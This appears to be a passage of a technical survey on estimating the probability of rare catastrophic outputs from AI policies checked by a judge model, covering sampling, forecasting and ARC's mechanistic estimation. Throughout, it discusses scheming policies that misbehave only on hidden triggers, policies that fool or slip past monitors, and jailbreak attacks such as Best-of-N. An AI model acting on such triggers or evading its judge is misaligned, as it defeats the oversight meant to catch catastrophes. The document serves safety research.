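Splitting needs a score S(y) that rises as a run gets closer to a flag, and a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which is the threshold for a flag. The flagged probability is then a product:

p = Pr(S ≥ L₁) × Pr(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_K₋₁)

Six factors of one tenth make one in a million, and a thousand runs are plenty to estimate a probability of one tenth. In practice, the procedure is:

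1. Draw 1,000 runs, score them, and set the first level so that the top tenth reach it.
2. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 runs again.
3. Make small random changes to the copies, rejecting any that would take a run below the level, until the copies differ from one another.
4. Set the next level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches the threshold.

A judge that answers only yes or no provides no intermediate levels. Testers could instead use its confidence, such as the probability it gives to the word "yes", but this helps only if confidence rises gradually on the way to a catastrophe. If a policy behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, there is no gradual rise for testers to follow.

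*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The score is the target token's margin over the most likely other token, which is negative when the target is behind. Because small changes are hard to make in text, the method changes the activation vector just before the model's final step, guided by a distribution fitted to real activations. The sampler may therefore count vectors that no actual text would produce, and an error in the fitted distribution carries over to the estimate.

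They also found that the best method depends on how one penalises errors. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ by p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, one that is ten times too low costs 6.7, and an estimate of zero costs infinitely much. Wu and Hilton avoided the infinities by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which testers would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu replace the score with

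∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Like Wu and Hilton's, this is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest estimate. When the parameter α is 1.5, an overestimate and an underestimate that are off by the same factor receive about the same penalty. Higher values of α increase the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates.

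With balanced penalties, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models. On the two-layer model it tied with one of the 2024 methods that extrapolate from internal values. That method won when underestimates were penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so their lead in 2024 may come partly from information that real testers lack.

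### Forecasting from the highest observed risks

Importance sampling and splitting both produce failures on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this could be dangerous if the failures are severe. Forecasting avoids the problem by measuring how close ordinary requests come to a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a request's elicitation probability u, the chance that the request leads to the behaviour in question if the model answers it once. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln u). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the share S of requests scoring above ψ often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

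ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n requests, they set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by a constant. If the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁵, that constant is 5/6, and the forecast for 100,000 requests is about 10⁻³·⁵, or one in 3,000.

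Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which suggests that some forecasts missed by several orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The study extrapolated across three orders of magnitude at most, and it assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the test.

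Schwarzer and Niekum explain that such forecasts go wrong because the highest scores in a small test are partly due to chance, the tail may curve away from the line, and the test may contain no example of some rare, dangerous kind of request. They tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, and for one set of prompts it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

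The proposed remedy is to train the model until its failures match the forecast. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. The drop in leaks depended on a safeguard that blocks changes that would raise the risk. In a run that lacked this safeguard and also kept the same split between test and deployment prompts throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

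Angell and colleagues combine the two approaches by using importance sampling to measure the risk of each request and then predicting the worst case among new requests. Their predictions were quite accurate, but the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the original set.

### What served as the judge

The simple judges in most of these experiments measure something other than harm.

| Study | What counted as the event | What this hides |
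|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | One particular token | Harm that depends on a whole answer or a series of actions |
| Jones and colleagues | A fixed sentence, a keyword or a multiple-choice answer | The same instructions in other words; harmless answers that contain the keyword |
| Dorman and colleagues | A high value from a readability formula | Whether the text means anything |
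| Schwarzer and Niekum | A password or offensive word as the first token | Anything later in the reply |
| Angell and colleagues, harmful requests | A score of at least 0.75 from a classifier based on the small model Gemma-2B | Harm that the classifier fails to recognise; its false alarms |
| Angell and colleagues, flattery and invented facts | Scores of at least 50 out of 100 for the trait and for coherence from GPT-OSS-120B, a prompted model | Cases just under either threshold; the model's own errors |

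Schwarzer and Niekum measured how many leaks their shortcut of judging only the first token would miss. They had a model write 8,064 longer replies in the password game, and 388 of them leaked the password. In 170 of those (44%), the leak came only after the first token, so the shortcut would have missed it, even though a simple text search could find every leak.

Wu and Hilton note that a prompted model could also serve as the judge. To define "writes buggy code", for example, testers could show the code to GPT-4, ask whether it contains bugs, and count every answer that ends in "YES". The estimation methods would work as before, but they would estimate how often GPT-4's answer ends in "YES".

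### The cost of verdicts

The judge must also give a verdict on each sample. Importance sampling with 1,000 samples for each of the 313 harmful requests takes 313,000 verdicts per model, while the ordinary samples used as a check take 3.13 million. If a judge that reasons at length cost ten cents a verdict, importance sampling would reduce the bill from $313,000 to $31,300. Dorman and colleagues generated about eight million texts for one of their curves. A readability formula can score those almost for free, but the same judge would cost about $800,000.

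Jones and colleagues met the same difficulty when they looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer instead of a fixed sentence. They needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, or at least a million in all. They suggest stopping the sampling early for requests that are clearly not among the riskiest, since the forecast uses only the top ten.

Dorman and colleagues suggest guiding the search with a score that takes less compute than the judge and tends to agree with it. The estimate remains correct on average because the formula still uses the judge's verdict, C(y). However, if the score is low for some kind of catastrophe, the search will rarely find examples of it for the judge to evaluate.

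### The search follows the judge

The best possible proposal is proportional to the policy's probability times the judge's verdict:

Q*(y) = P(y)·C(y) / p

Under Q*, every draw is a flagged run with weight p, so a single draw would give p without error. Nobody can construct this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown p, but practical methods are designed to approximate it. Angell and colleagues choose the steering settings that bring their unsafe model closest to Q*. In splitting, the runs that survive the last level follow Q* if the procedure works perfectly.

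Q* contains only the outputs that the judge flags, in the proportions in which the policy produces them, so the share of real catastrophes is s·r/p. In the one-in-a-million case from the previous section, that share is 0.9 out of 100.9, so a thousand draws from the ideal proposal would contain about nine catastrophes and 991 false alarms. Catastrophes that the judge misses have C(y) = 0, so they would never appear. The estimate of p would be exact, but more samples or a better proposal would not bring it closer to the true risk.

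Something similar happened in the search for difficult children's stories. Many of the highest-scoring texts were gibberish, including one about a friend named "Trurururu" that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The readability formula counts characters per word, so a very long word makes a text rate as extremely hard to read. The method correctly estimated how often the formula gives a high score, but anyone worried about overly complex prose would have learned little from that estimate.

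False alarms also distort safety tests that use learned judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined attacks on four language models, using the same StrongREJECT classifier as Angell and colleagues but with a lower threshold. People then reviewed 6,642 answers that the classifier had flagged as harmful. The paper's counts and percentages contradict each other, so the share that people considered harmless was either 22% or 78%. False alarms especially inflated the measured success of Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful. Other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of the reviewed answers, though this test was harder than ordinary use because one classifier had already flagged every answer. Because people reviewed only flagged answers, the study could not measure how many harmful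 ones the classifier had missed.

The more answers are sampled, the more likely the judge is to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that never wrote anything harmful would then seem to fail on 63% of requests. The classifier in Angell and colleagues' test can't be that unreliable on every model, because it flagged answers from Olmo-3-7B, the best performer, on only 17.9% of requests. But it flagged answers from Llama-3.1-8B on 74% of requests, and only human review could separate the harmful answers from the false alarms.

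Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judges make mistakes that can distort the estimates. They add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that escapes detection. Importance sampling counts such harm as zero even when the unsafe model produces it often.

The weights do not depend on the judge, so human reviewers could label the draws from an unsafe model, both flagged and unflagged, and use their labels in place of C(y) in the formula. This would estimate the true risk r directly. If the unsafe model made catastrophes common enough, the estimate might take hundreds or thousands of labels instead of the 100 million needed for random outputs. The unflagged draws would also reveal some of the judge's misses. For this purpose, testers should not tune the proposal to the judge, because the ideal proposal for estimating p produces no unflagged runs. The estimate would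 still leave out any catastrophe that the reviewers failed to recognise, and probably any that the unsafe model rarely produced.

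## Estimating by analysing policy and judge as one network

Sampling can measure the flagged probability p only if some runs end in a flag or come close to one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate p from the weights of the policy and the judge instead. A policy that behaves well on every input anyone tries may still contain a mechanism that could cause a catastrophe, and ARC hopes to find that mechanism and estimate how often it would activate.

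### From the input to the verdict, one layer at a time

If the judge is a neural network, then C∘M is also one, with the judge's layers stacked on top of the policy's. Each layer turns a list of numbers, called activations, into another list. If x₀ is the input and fᵢ is the operation layer i performs, then xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ). After L layers, x_L is the verdict, 0 or 1.

Drawing the input at random from D makes the activations at every layer random as well. Their exact distributions are too complicated to write down, so ARC approximates each one by a member of some simple family:

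1. Describe the inputs by a distribution P₀ from the family.
2. Work out what the first layer does to inputs drawn from P₀, and choose the distribution P₁ from the family that fits the result best.
3. Do the same for every later layer, first in the policy and then in the judge.
4. Take the probability that the last distribution, P_L, gives to a verdict of 1 as the estimate of p.

ARC calls this layer-by-layer activation modelling. If P₀ is a list of particular inputs, the procedure amounts to running each of them, which is ordinary testing. It improves on testing when P₀ is a distribution broad enough to include catastrophic inputs that nobody has found.

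### Matching means and covariances

In ARC's simplest version, every distribution is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. Its parameters are the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair of activations, which measures how strongly the two vary together. At each layer, ARC chooses the Gaussian with the same means and covariances as the layer's output. Among all Gaussians, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the output's actual distribution. KL divergence is a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another.

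Multiplying by a weight matrix W turns a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ into another Gaussian, with mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ, so this step is exact. The error comes from the nonlinear step, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a single activation is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then after ReLU its mean is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34. The Gaussian with this mean and variance places about a quarter of its probability below zero, although ReLU never outputs a negative number. It also gives values above 4 a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, when the true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 90,000 times as high.

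A Gaussian can therefore fit typical behaviour well and still be badly wrong about rare events. In the talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton said that a Gaussian fitted to small language models' final scores did not capture the tails. Hilton's group then split each set of scores into two parts and recombined parts from different samples, as if the two were independent. Importance sampling performed better than this method and others in Wu and Hilton's experiment.

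### Independent features

ARC's other version models the distribution of each layer's activations using a sum of features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations and might correspond to a concept such as "explosives". To sample a layer's activations from this distribution, one picks a strength for each feature independently, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results.

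Researchers already extract features from language models with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. But these networks learn from recorded activations, which probably include no catastrophes if catastrophes are rare. ARC instead proposes to derive each layer's features from those of the previous layer, by minimising a bound on the KL divergence that can be calculated without samples. In principle, this calculation accounts for events too rare to appear in any recording.

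In practice, the approximation may give those events almost no weight, because KL divergence is an average over everything the network does. If an event has a probability of one in a million and the approximation gives it one in a trillion, this millionfold error adds only about 0.000013 to the divergence. Estimating the frequency of a common feature as 49% instead of 50% adds about 16 times as much. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which could be crucial for predicting catastrophes but nearly useless for describing ordinary behaviour. ARC has no replacement for KL divergence that would preserve such features, and lists finding one as a major open question.

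Features would make it possible to estimate probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. ARC imagines a judge that represents each suggested action as a point in an abstract space and flags the action if the point lies too far out in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose the policy contains, for each direction, a feature that pushes actions that way, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

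Almost all of that reduction comes from assuming that the features are independent. If a single cause switches on all 20 features, the probability is one in 100. A LessWrong commenter on ARC's proposal pointed out that a scheming policy could easily have this structure. A policy that planned to strike once somebody factored RSA-2048 might run many checks to make sure that nobody was fooling it. Genuine factors would pass every check, so multiplying the checks' separate probabilities would understate the risk by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of checks.

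The same assumption can also exaggerate risk. The reader gave the example of a model that will invent fake bioweapon instructions for a science-fiction story but never gives real ones. An estimate that treated "gives instructions" and "the instructions are real" as independent would include a danger that did not exist. The reader concluded that accurate estimates require something like an understanding of the text, which would be hard to get from a purely mechanical calculation. ARC's side agreed that the plan was unlikely to work in full, and was open to learning some of the correlations from experiments.

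### Best guesses and guaranteed bounds

Researchers in certified robustness also track sets of possible activations through a network, but they do so to obtain guarantees. In interval bound propagation, they calculate lower and upper bounds on each activation, layer by layer. If the upper bound on the final score is below the threshold for a flag, no input in the chosen region can trigger one. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies training methods that compute such a bound on a network's worst-case loss and train the network to lower it.

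Intervals widen quickly with depth because they ignore how activations depend on each other. Suppose a and b both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these two and halves the result, which gives a again. But interval arithmetic ignores that both values were computed from the same a and b, so it gives a range from −2 to 2, twice as wide as the true range. If the network repeats this pair of steps ten times, the calculated range is 1,024 times too wide after 20 layers. The Gaussian method makes no error here, because it tracks covariances and every step is linear.

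ARC's side told the LessWrong reader that it prefers best guesses because it does not expect formally verified estimates to be possible in general. Producing an accurate estimate is at least NP-hard even without a proof, so computer scientists expect that no efficient method can do this for every network.

A best guess can still be useful for such problems, as one of ARC's examples shows. The example is a logic puzzle with five true-or-false variables and three rules. Each rule involves three of the variables and fails for one of their eight combinations. A guess that treats the rules as independent puts the probability that a random assignment satisfies all three at (7/8)³, or about 67%. The correct figure is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%. The guess is slightly too high because no two of these rules can fail at once, which a closer look at the puzzle would reveal.

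A guaranteed bound that becomes too wide is useless but still true, whereas a best guess can be far too low without any warning. ARC's side acknowledged that it is hard to know whether the guesses are reasonable, especially once developers train a policy to lower them. Nobody can check a flagged probability of 10⁻¹² by counting. Testers can compare the method with sampling on more common events, but the ReLU example shows that a method can fit well there and still have a huge error in the tail.

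### Two flaws that ARC concedes

ARC considers its layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly because it is easy to explain. One flaw is that the method discards the history of each activation, so it can miss the connection when two layers carry out the same computation.

The other flaw is that a simple distribution nearly always includes combinations of activations that no input can produce. If a later part of the network checks the earlier activations for consistency, the check passes on every real input but appears to fail some of the time under the approximate distribution. The resulting estimate may be unrelated to the network's real behaviour.

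Allowing only combinations that real inputs produce leads to a different error. ARC imagines a function with N possible inputs that is equally likely to have one trigger or none, and finding out which would take too much computation. A sensible estimate of the chance that a random input is the trigger is 1/(2N). But a distribution over real inputs gives an estimate above zero only if it includes an actual trigger. Nobody can find one, so the estimate would be zero. ARC concludes that estimates should come directly from summary statistics such as means and correlations, even if no actual distribution has exactly those statistics.

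Consistency checks would be common in C∘M, since ARC wants its judge to check the policy's answers for contradictions.

### What the judge adds to the difficulty

The examples so far treat the judge as a few extra layers, but a judge good enough to recognise subtle catastrophes would need many more. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests building one from several copies of GPT-5 that deliberate and investigate whether the policy is doing anything suspicious. Suppose the policy and the judge each have 100 layers, the policy answers in a single pass, and the judge writes 5,000 words of reasoning before its verdict, with one pass per word. The approximation then has to stay accurate through 100 layers of policy followed by 500,000 layers of judge.

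The judge's choice of each word causes a separate problem. If two candidate words have scores of 2.01 and 2.00, a judge that always takes the top score writes the first, but a tiny change in the input could make it write the second and change the rest of its reasoning. After such a choice, the possible activations fall into two clusters, and the mean of a single Gaussian covering both may lie in the empty space between them. Keeping a separate Gaussian for each cluster soon becomes impossible, because 40 choices between two words produce about a trillion possible texts.

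The LessWrong reader asked how ARC planned to deal with a judge that had many more layers than the policy. ARC's side replied that a model's own reasoning stays coherent as it gets longer, so something must be stabilising it, and an estimate that captured that effect should not get much worse with length either. ARC's side expected that capturing it would require tracking high-level properties of the reasoning rather than individual activations. This argument is plausible for a judge that reaches the same verdict by many routes, but a rare flag may well come from the few routes where the reasoning does not stabilise as usual, and those are the routes that matter for p.

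ARC's side also discussed judges made of several models that exchange messages. Some relevant facts would then be in the messages, some inside the networks, and some might be spread across both. ARC's side argued that such a spread-out fact can affect the verdict only when one of the models processes it, so a method that could analyse each model would have a way to reach it. When someone raised longer, interactive behaviour after his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton agreed that the method would have to handle sampled text and calls to programs such as Python, and called this "scarily ambitious".

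### The judge may be much larger than the policy

ARC believes it must model all layers together instead of one at a time, because distant layers can share information. The reader objected to the amount of computation this would take. Even tracking correlations only between pairs of layers takes work that grows with the square of the network's size. The reader compared this to the computation needed to train the policy, and expected the real amount to be much higher, partly because the judge would be so much larger.

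For example, if the judge is ten times the size of the policy, the composed system is 11 times the size of the policy alone and has 121 times as many pairs to track. Of every 121 pairs, one is within the policy, 20 link the policy and the judge, and 100 are within the judge.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) side answered that the analysis should need no more resources than training used to produce the model. Training selected some of the correlations because they improved performance and left the rest more or less to chance. The analysis would track the selected ones and treat the others as random. ARC illustrates this with an AI that acts catastrophically whenever its input solves a particular logic puzzle. If the puzzle is random, treating its rules as independent gives a reasonable estimate of the risk. If training chose a puzzle with unusually many solutions, that estimate could be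 much too low, but training must have had access to the information that makes the puzzle unusual. ARC wants to run a second process alongside training that starts from the estimate for a random network and updates it with each piece of structure that training adds.

This answer is reasonable for the policy, since its developers control its training, but less convincing for the judge. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), one researcher's account of the agenda, explains why watching the training matters. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If a finished network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record structure as training creates it. Analysing C∘M would then also require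 a record of the judge's training, which a developer who builds the judge from another company's finished model would not have.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began to measure its progress against random sampling. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that if random sampling can estimate some property of a network, a "mechanistic" method can estimate it at least as well with a similar amount of computation, provided the method is also given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation is a string of data at most about as large as the network, and people need not be able to understand it.

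ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that the method may not assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes inputs of n bits, and a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0. If 100 tested inputs each give an output of 1, a sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it would count an output of 1 for each of the 100 tested inputs and keep the predicted average of 0 for the rest. Raising the estimate would require an explanation of why the network outputs 1. Under this rule, a clean test record would not count in favour of a policy that behaves well only during tests.

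For the flagged probability, the accuracy requirement is

(p̂ − p)² ≤ ε²·p(1 − p)

in about the time it takes to run the policy and judge 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the average squared error of a sampling estimate from that many runs. An explanation could meet this requirement simply by stating p, so ARC's full version adds a random context to the network's input and requires accuracy on average over contexts. In a more practical version, a second algorithm constructs the explanation during training and takes no longer than the training itself. ARC considers a doubling of the training cost a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

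Matching sampling's accuracy is not enough for rare flags, however, because an estimate of zero already satisfies the inequality when p is much smaller than ε². With a budget of a million runs and a p of one in a billion, guessing zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, well below the permitted 10⁻¹⁵. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point with a lock that opens on exactly one combination. Guessing that the chance of opening it is zero takes no work and has a tiny squared error.

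ARC therefore expects that a mechanistic method good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, although the principle does not guarantee this. Suppose the judge raises a flag only when three conditions all hold, and analysis of the policy shows that they are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, then p is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities, whereas estimating p directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

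### Results on random networks

ARC's most complete result so far concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate multiplication by a weight matrix with a simple function such as ReLU. The weights are random, the inputs are Gaussian, and the task is to estimate the average output of one particular network without running it.

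The method extends the Gaussian version of layer-by-layer modelling by carrying all cumulants up to some order K from layer to layer. Cumulants are a series of statistics whose first two orders are means and covariances. The third and higher orders are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. In a wide random network, each activation is close to Gaussian because it is a sum of many small contributions, so a few orders describe its distribution well. The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n, the number of activations per layer, increases.

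For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, Wu and colleagues prove that the method needs time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activations, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code.

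The researchers also tested rare events, defined as an activation near the output exceeding 3. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, a hundred times too rare to measure with that many samples. It continued to outperform the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly one in 50 million. This is direct evidence that analysis can estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. However, the network had only three ReLU layers, and the test used a fixed threshold of 3 instead of a learned judge.

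These results would not cover a judge that reasons at length, because its computation would be too deep. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for a network with L hidden layers of width n. For 500,000 layers of width 10,000, L/n is 50, so raising K by tracking more cumulants would not shrink this bound. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks. A judge that writes one word at a time also reuses the same weights in every pass. The Alignment Research Center expects even random networks that reuse their weights to be much harder than MLPs, because complex structure can arise in them by chance.

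### From random to trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so a method that works on random networks and can be updated after each training step would also work on the finished network. The update is still unsolved. Training can make a few high-order cumulants very important, and a method that tracks only low orders would miss them. ARC hopes that an explanation built up during training could be used to identify which ones to track.

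This is hard even for very small networks. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on a 432-parameter model in the collection. By 2025 it had made substantial progress on wide networks with one hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights, but it had not solved that case either. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to attract outside help, but the contest is about random MLPs rather than trained networks.

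Work on the judge has advanced even less. The plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* requires a precisely defined function that scores the policy's outputs, which is C's role in the composed system. The author calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and says ARC has spent very little time on it recently. One unsolved problem is distinguishing actions that improve the world from actions that merely persuade the user that it has improved.

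ARC plans to protect against a policy that fools the judge by detecting when the judge passes an output for an unusual reason. According to the June 2026 account, this work has mostly been set aside for now, and its author cannot explain how the detection would work. Progress on estimation would therefore not narrow the gap between p and the true risk r.

ARC's executive director, who returned to the organisation in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan depends on the assumptions that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training them. The director thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. If the plan is going to fail, the director sees a significant chance that ARC will find out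 within six to twelve months.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

The former ARC researcher whose critique appeared in 2025 doubts that estimating low probabilities will ever be useful. The most serious complaint is the lack of results. At the time, ARC had a simple method that did worse than importance sampling and a mathematical result in a toy setting. According to the June 2026 account, much of what is now central to the agenda came later. The new results weaken the complaint, since ARC can now beat sampling on a rare event in a network it has not run. But the question in the critique was how likely ChatGPT is to end an answer with a particular threat, and ARC's work on random networks is far from answering it.

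Another objection is that ARC's standard of success is unclear. ARC often said that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows", or what training "knows". After a year at ARC, the critic still could not explain what this meant. If it refers to a probability that a scheming policy actually uses in its planning, the task is to extract a belief from a model that would hide it. This is the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and carrying distributions through layers does not obviously help with it. The matching sampling principle partly answers the objection, because anyone can compare a method's error with that of sampling. But it does not settle how accurate an estimate must be to expose a scheming policy, and an estimate of zero can pass the comparison when flags are rare enough.

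The critic also doubts that anyone can construct suitable input distributions. Every sample should look realistic, and the attacker has to foresee that the policy might misbehave somewhere in the distribution without being able to name an input where it does. Hilton's answer in the talk was to randomise whatever the attacker can't get right. If a policy misbehaves only when it detects that the year is 2032, a fake newspaper with the wrong president would reveal the test, but a distribution over many possible names and events might include a convincing combination. The estimation method could then detect that several internal checks would all pass at once, even if nobody could produce such a newspaper. This seems workable for dates and names, but it is much harder to see what to randomise when nobody knows what would trigger the misbehaviour.

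For a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, random guesses would almost never be correct. *Competing with sampling* proposes allowing distributions that people can describe but not sample from, such as one where the input always contains the correct factors. If a method could work with such a distribution, this would remove the critic's difficulty for triggers that somebody thinks to describe. A policy could still use a trigger that no attacker has considered. ARC responds that the estimate should include whatever the policy has inferred about its future inputs, which leads back to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

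Finally, the critic argues that a network's weights do not reveal how often unusual properties of real requests occur together. According to the June 2026 account, ARC does have to measure such facts from data, but this is not dangerous because nobody has optimised the world's requests to deceive ARC, whereas training may have produced a policy that does deceive. One could therefore estimate the input distribution from samples and analyse only the networks mechanistically. ARC has spent little time on the details. The argument is weaker for requests from people trying to provoke a catastrophe, who choose them to get past the policy's safeguards and may also choose them to get past the judge.

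## Replacing the policy or the judge with a simpler summary

When the judge reasons for thousands of steps, the combined network C∘M is far too deep for current methods to analyse as a whole. Engineers who check the safety of aircraft and cars face a similar obstacle when one component is a large neural network, and they often replace that component with an abstraction, a simpler stand-in that keeps only what the analysis needs. If testers could do the same for the policy or the judge, they could study the two separately and combine the results.

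An abstraction is sound if it never understates what the component can do. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) gives a precise version for a network N that produces a single score. The method builds a smaller network N̄ such that N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x. If N̄ never exceeds the threshold for a flag, neither does N. The equivalent requirement for probabilities is p̂ ≥ p, where p̂ is the flagged probability calculated with the abstraction. An approximate abstraction comes close to the component's usual behaviour but can err in either direction.

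Whether a stand-in for the judge is sound depends on what we use it to bound. To bound p from above, it must flag every output that the real judge flags, and extra flags don't invalidate the bound. To bound the missed risk, it must flag nothing that the real judge passes, because an extra flag could count a missed catastrophe as caught. A stand-in that flagged everything would give a valid but useless upper bound on p, and it would put the missed risk at zero even if the real judge missed catastrophes.

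### Exact separation through the output distribution

If the judge sees only the output, p depends on the policy only through its output distribution. Let P(y) be the probability that the policy outputs y when the input comes from D. Then

p = Σ P(y)·C(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Two policies with completely different internals have the same p if their output distributions match. If the judge also sees the input, the same holds for the joint distribution of input and output:

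p = Σ P(x, y)·C(x, y)

Blowing up a derelict bridge is sensible, but blowing up one full of traffic is catastrophic. Suppose requests about the two kinds of bridge are equally common, and a policy recommends demolition for the bridges in use and repair for the derelict ones. This policy has the same output distribution as one that gets both right, so a judge given only the recommendations would assign both policies the same p.

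In principle, therefore, one team could always work out the policy's distribution while another studied the judge, and neither would have to look inside the other's network. If the judge questions the policy, the summary must also cover the policy's answers to every question the judge might ask.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible 500-token answers. That is too many to list their probabilities, so any usable summary will give a slightly different distribution, P̂. The total variation distance between P and P̂ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. The outputs that a judge flags form one such set, so p̂ can differ from p by at most this distance, and for the least favourable judge it differs by exactly that much. If p is one in a million, even a distance of 0.001, which would be excellent for most purposes, means that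 p̂ could be anything from zero to about a thousand times p.

A summary for one known judge can be much smaller. If the judge searches for a particular string, the summary only needs the probability that the string appears. More generally, if the verdict depends only on a few features of the output, the joint distribution of those features gives p exactly. Nobody has a list of these features for a large learned judge, and a feature that hardly affects ordinary verdicts may determine the rare ones.

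### When the judge repeats the policy's computation

An example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows how a reasonable summary can leave out the one fact that matters. ARC uses it to criticise layer-by-layer modelling, but it applies equally well when the split is between policy and judge. Let h be a pseudorandom function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, in a pattern too complicated to predict without computing h. The policy outputs the pair (x, h(x)). The judge computes h(x) itself and raises a flag if its result matches the policy's bit.

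The two always match, so p is 1. An analyst who summarises the policy might record the distribution of x and how often the bit is 1, which is half the time. Nothing simple connects the bit to x, so the analyst treats them as independent and gets p̂ = 1/2. If the policy outputs k such bits and the judge flags only a complete match, p is still 1 but p̂ falls to 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

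A single test run would expose this error because the judge would flag the output, but the error is much harder to notice when catastrophes are rare. If a policy writes 40 bits but gets them all right on only one request in a million, p is 10⁻⁶ and p̂ is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². Ten thousand test runs would almost certainly produce no flags, so they would not reveal that the estimate is wrong.

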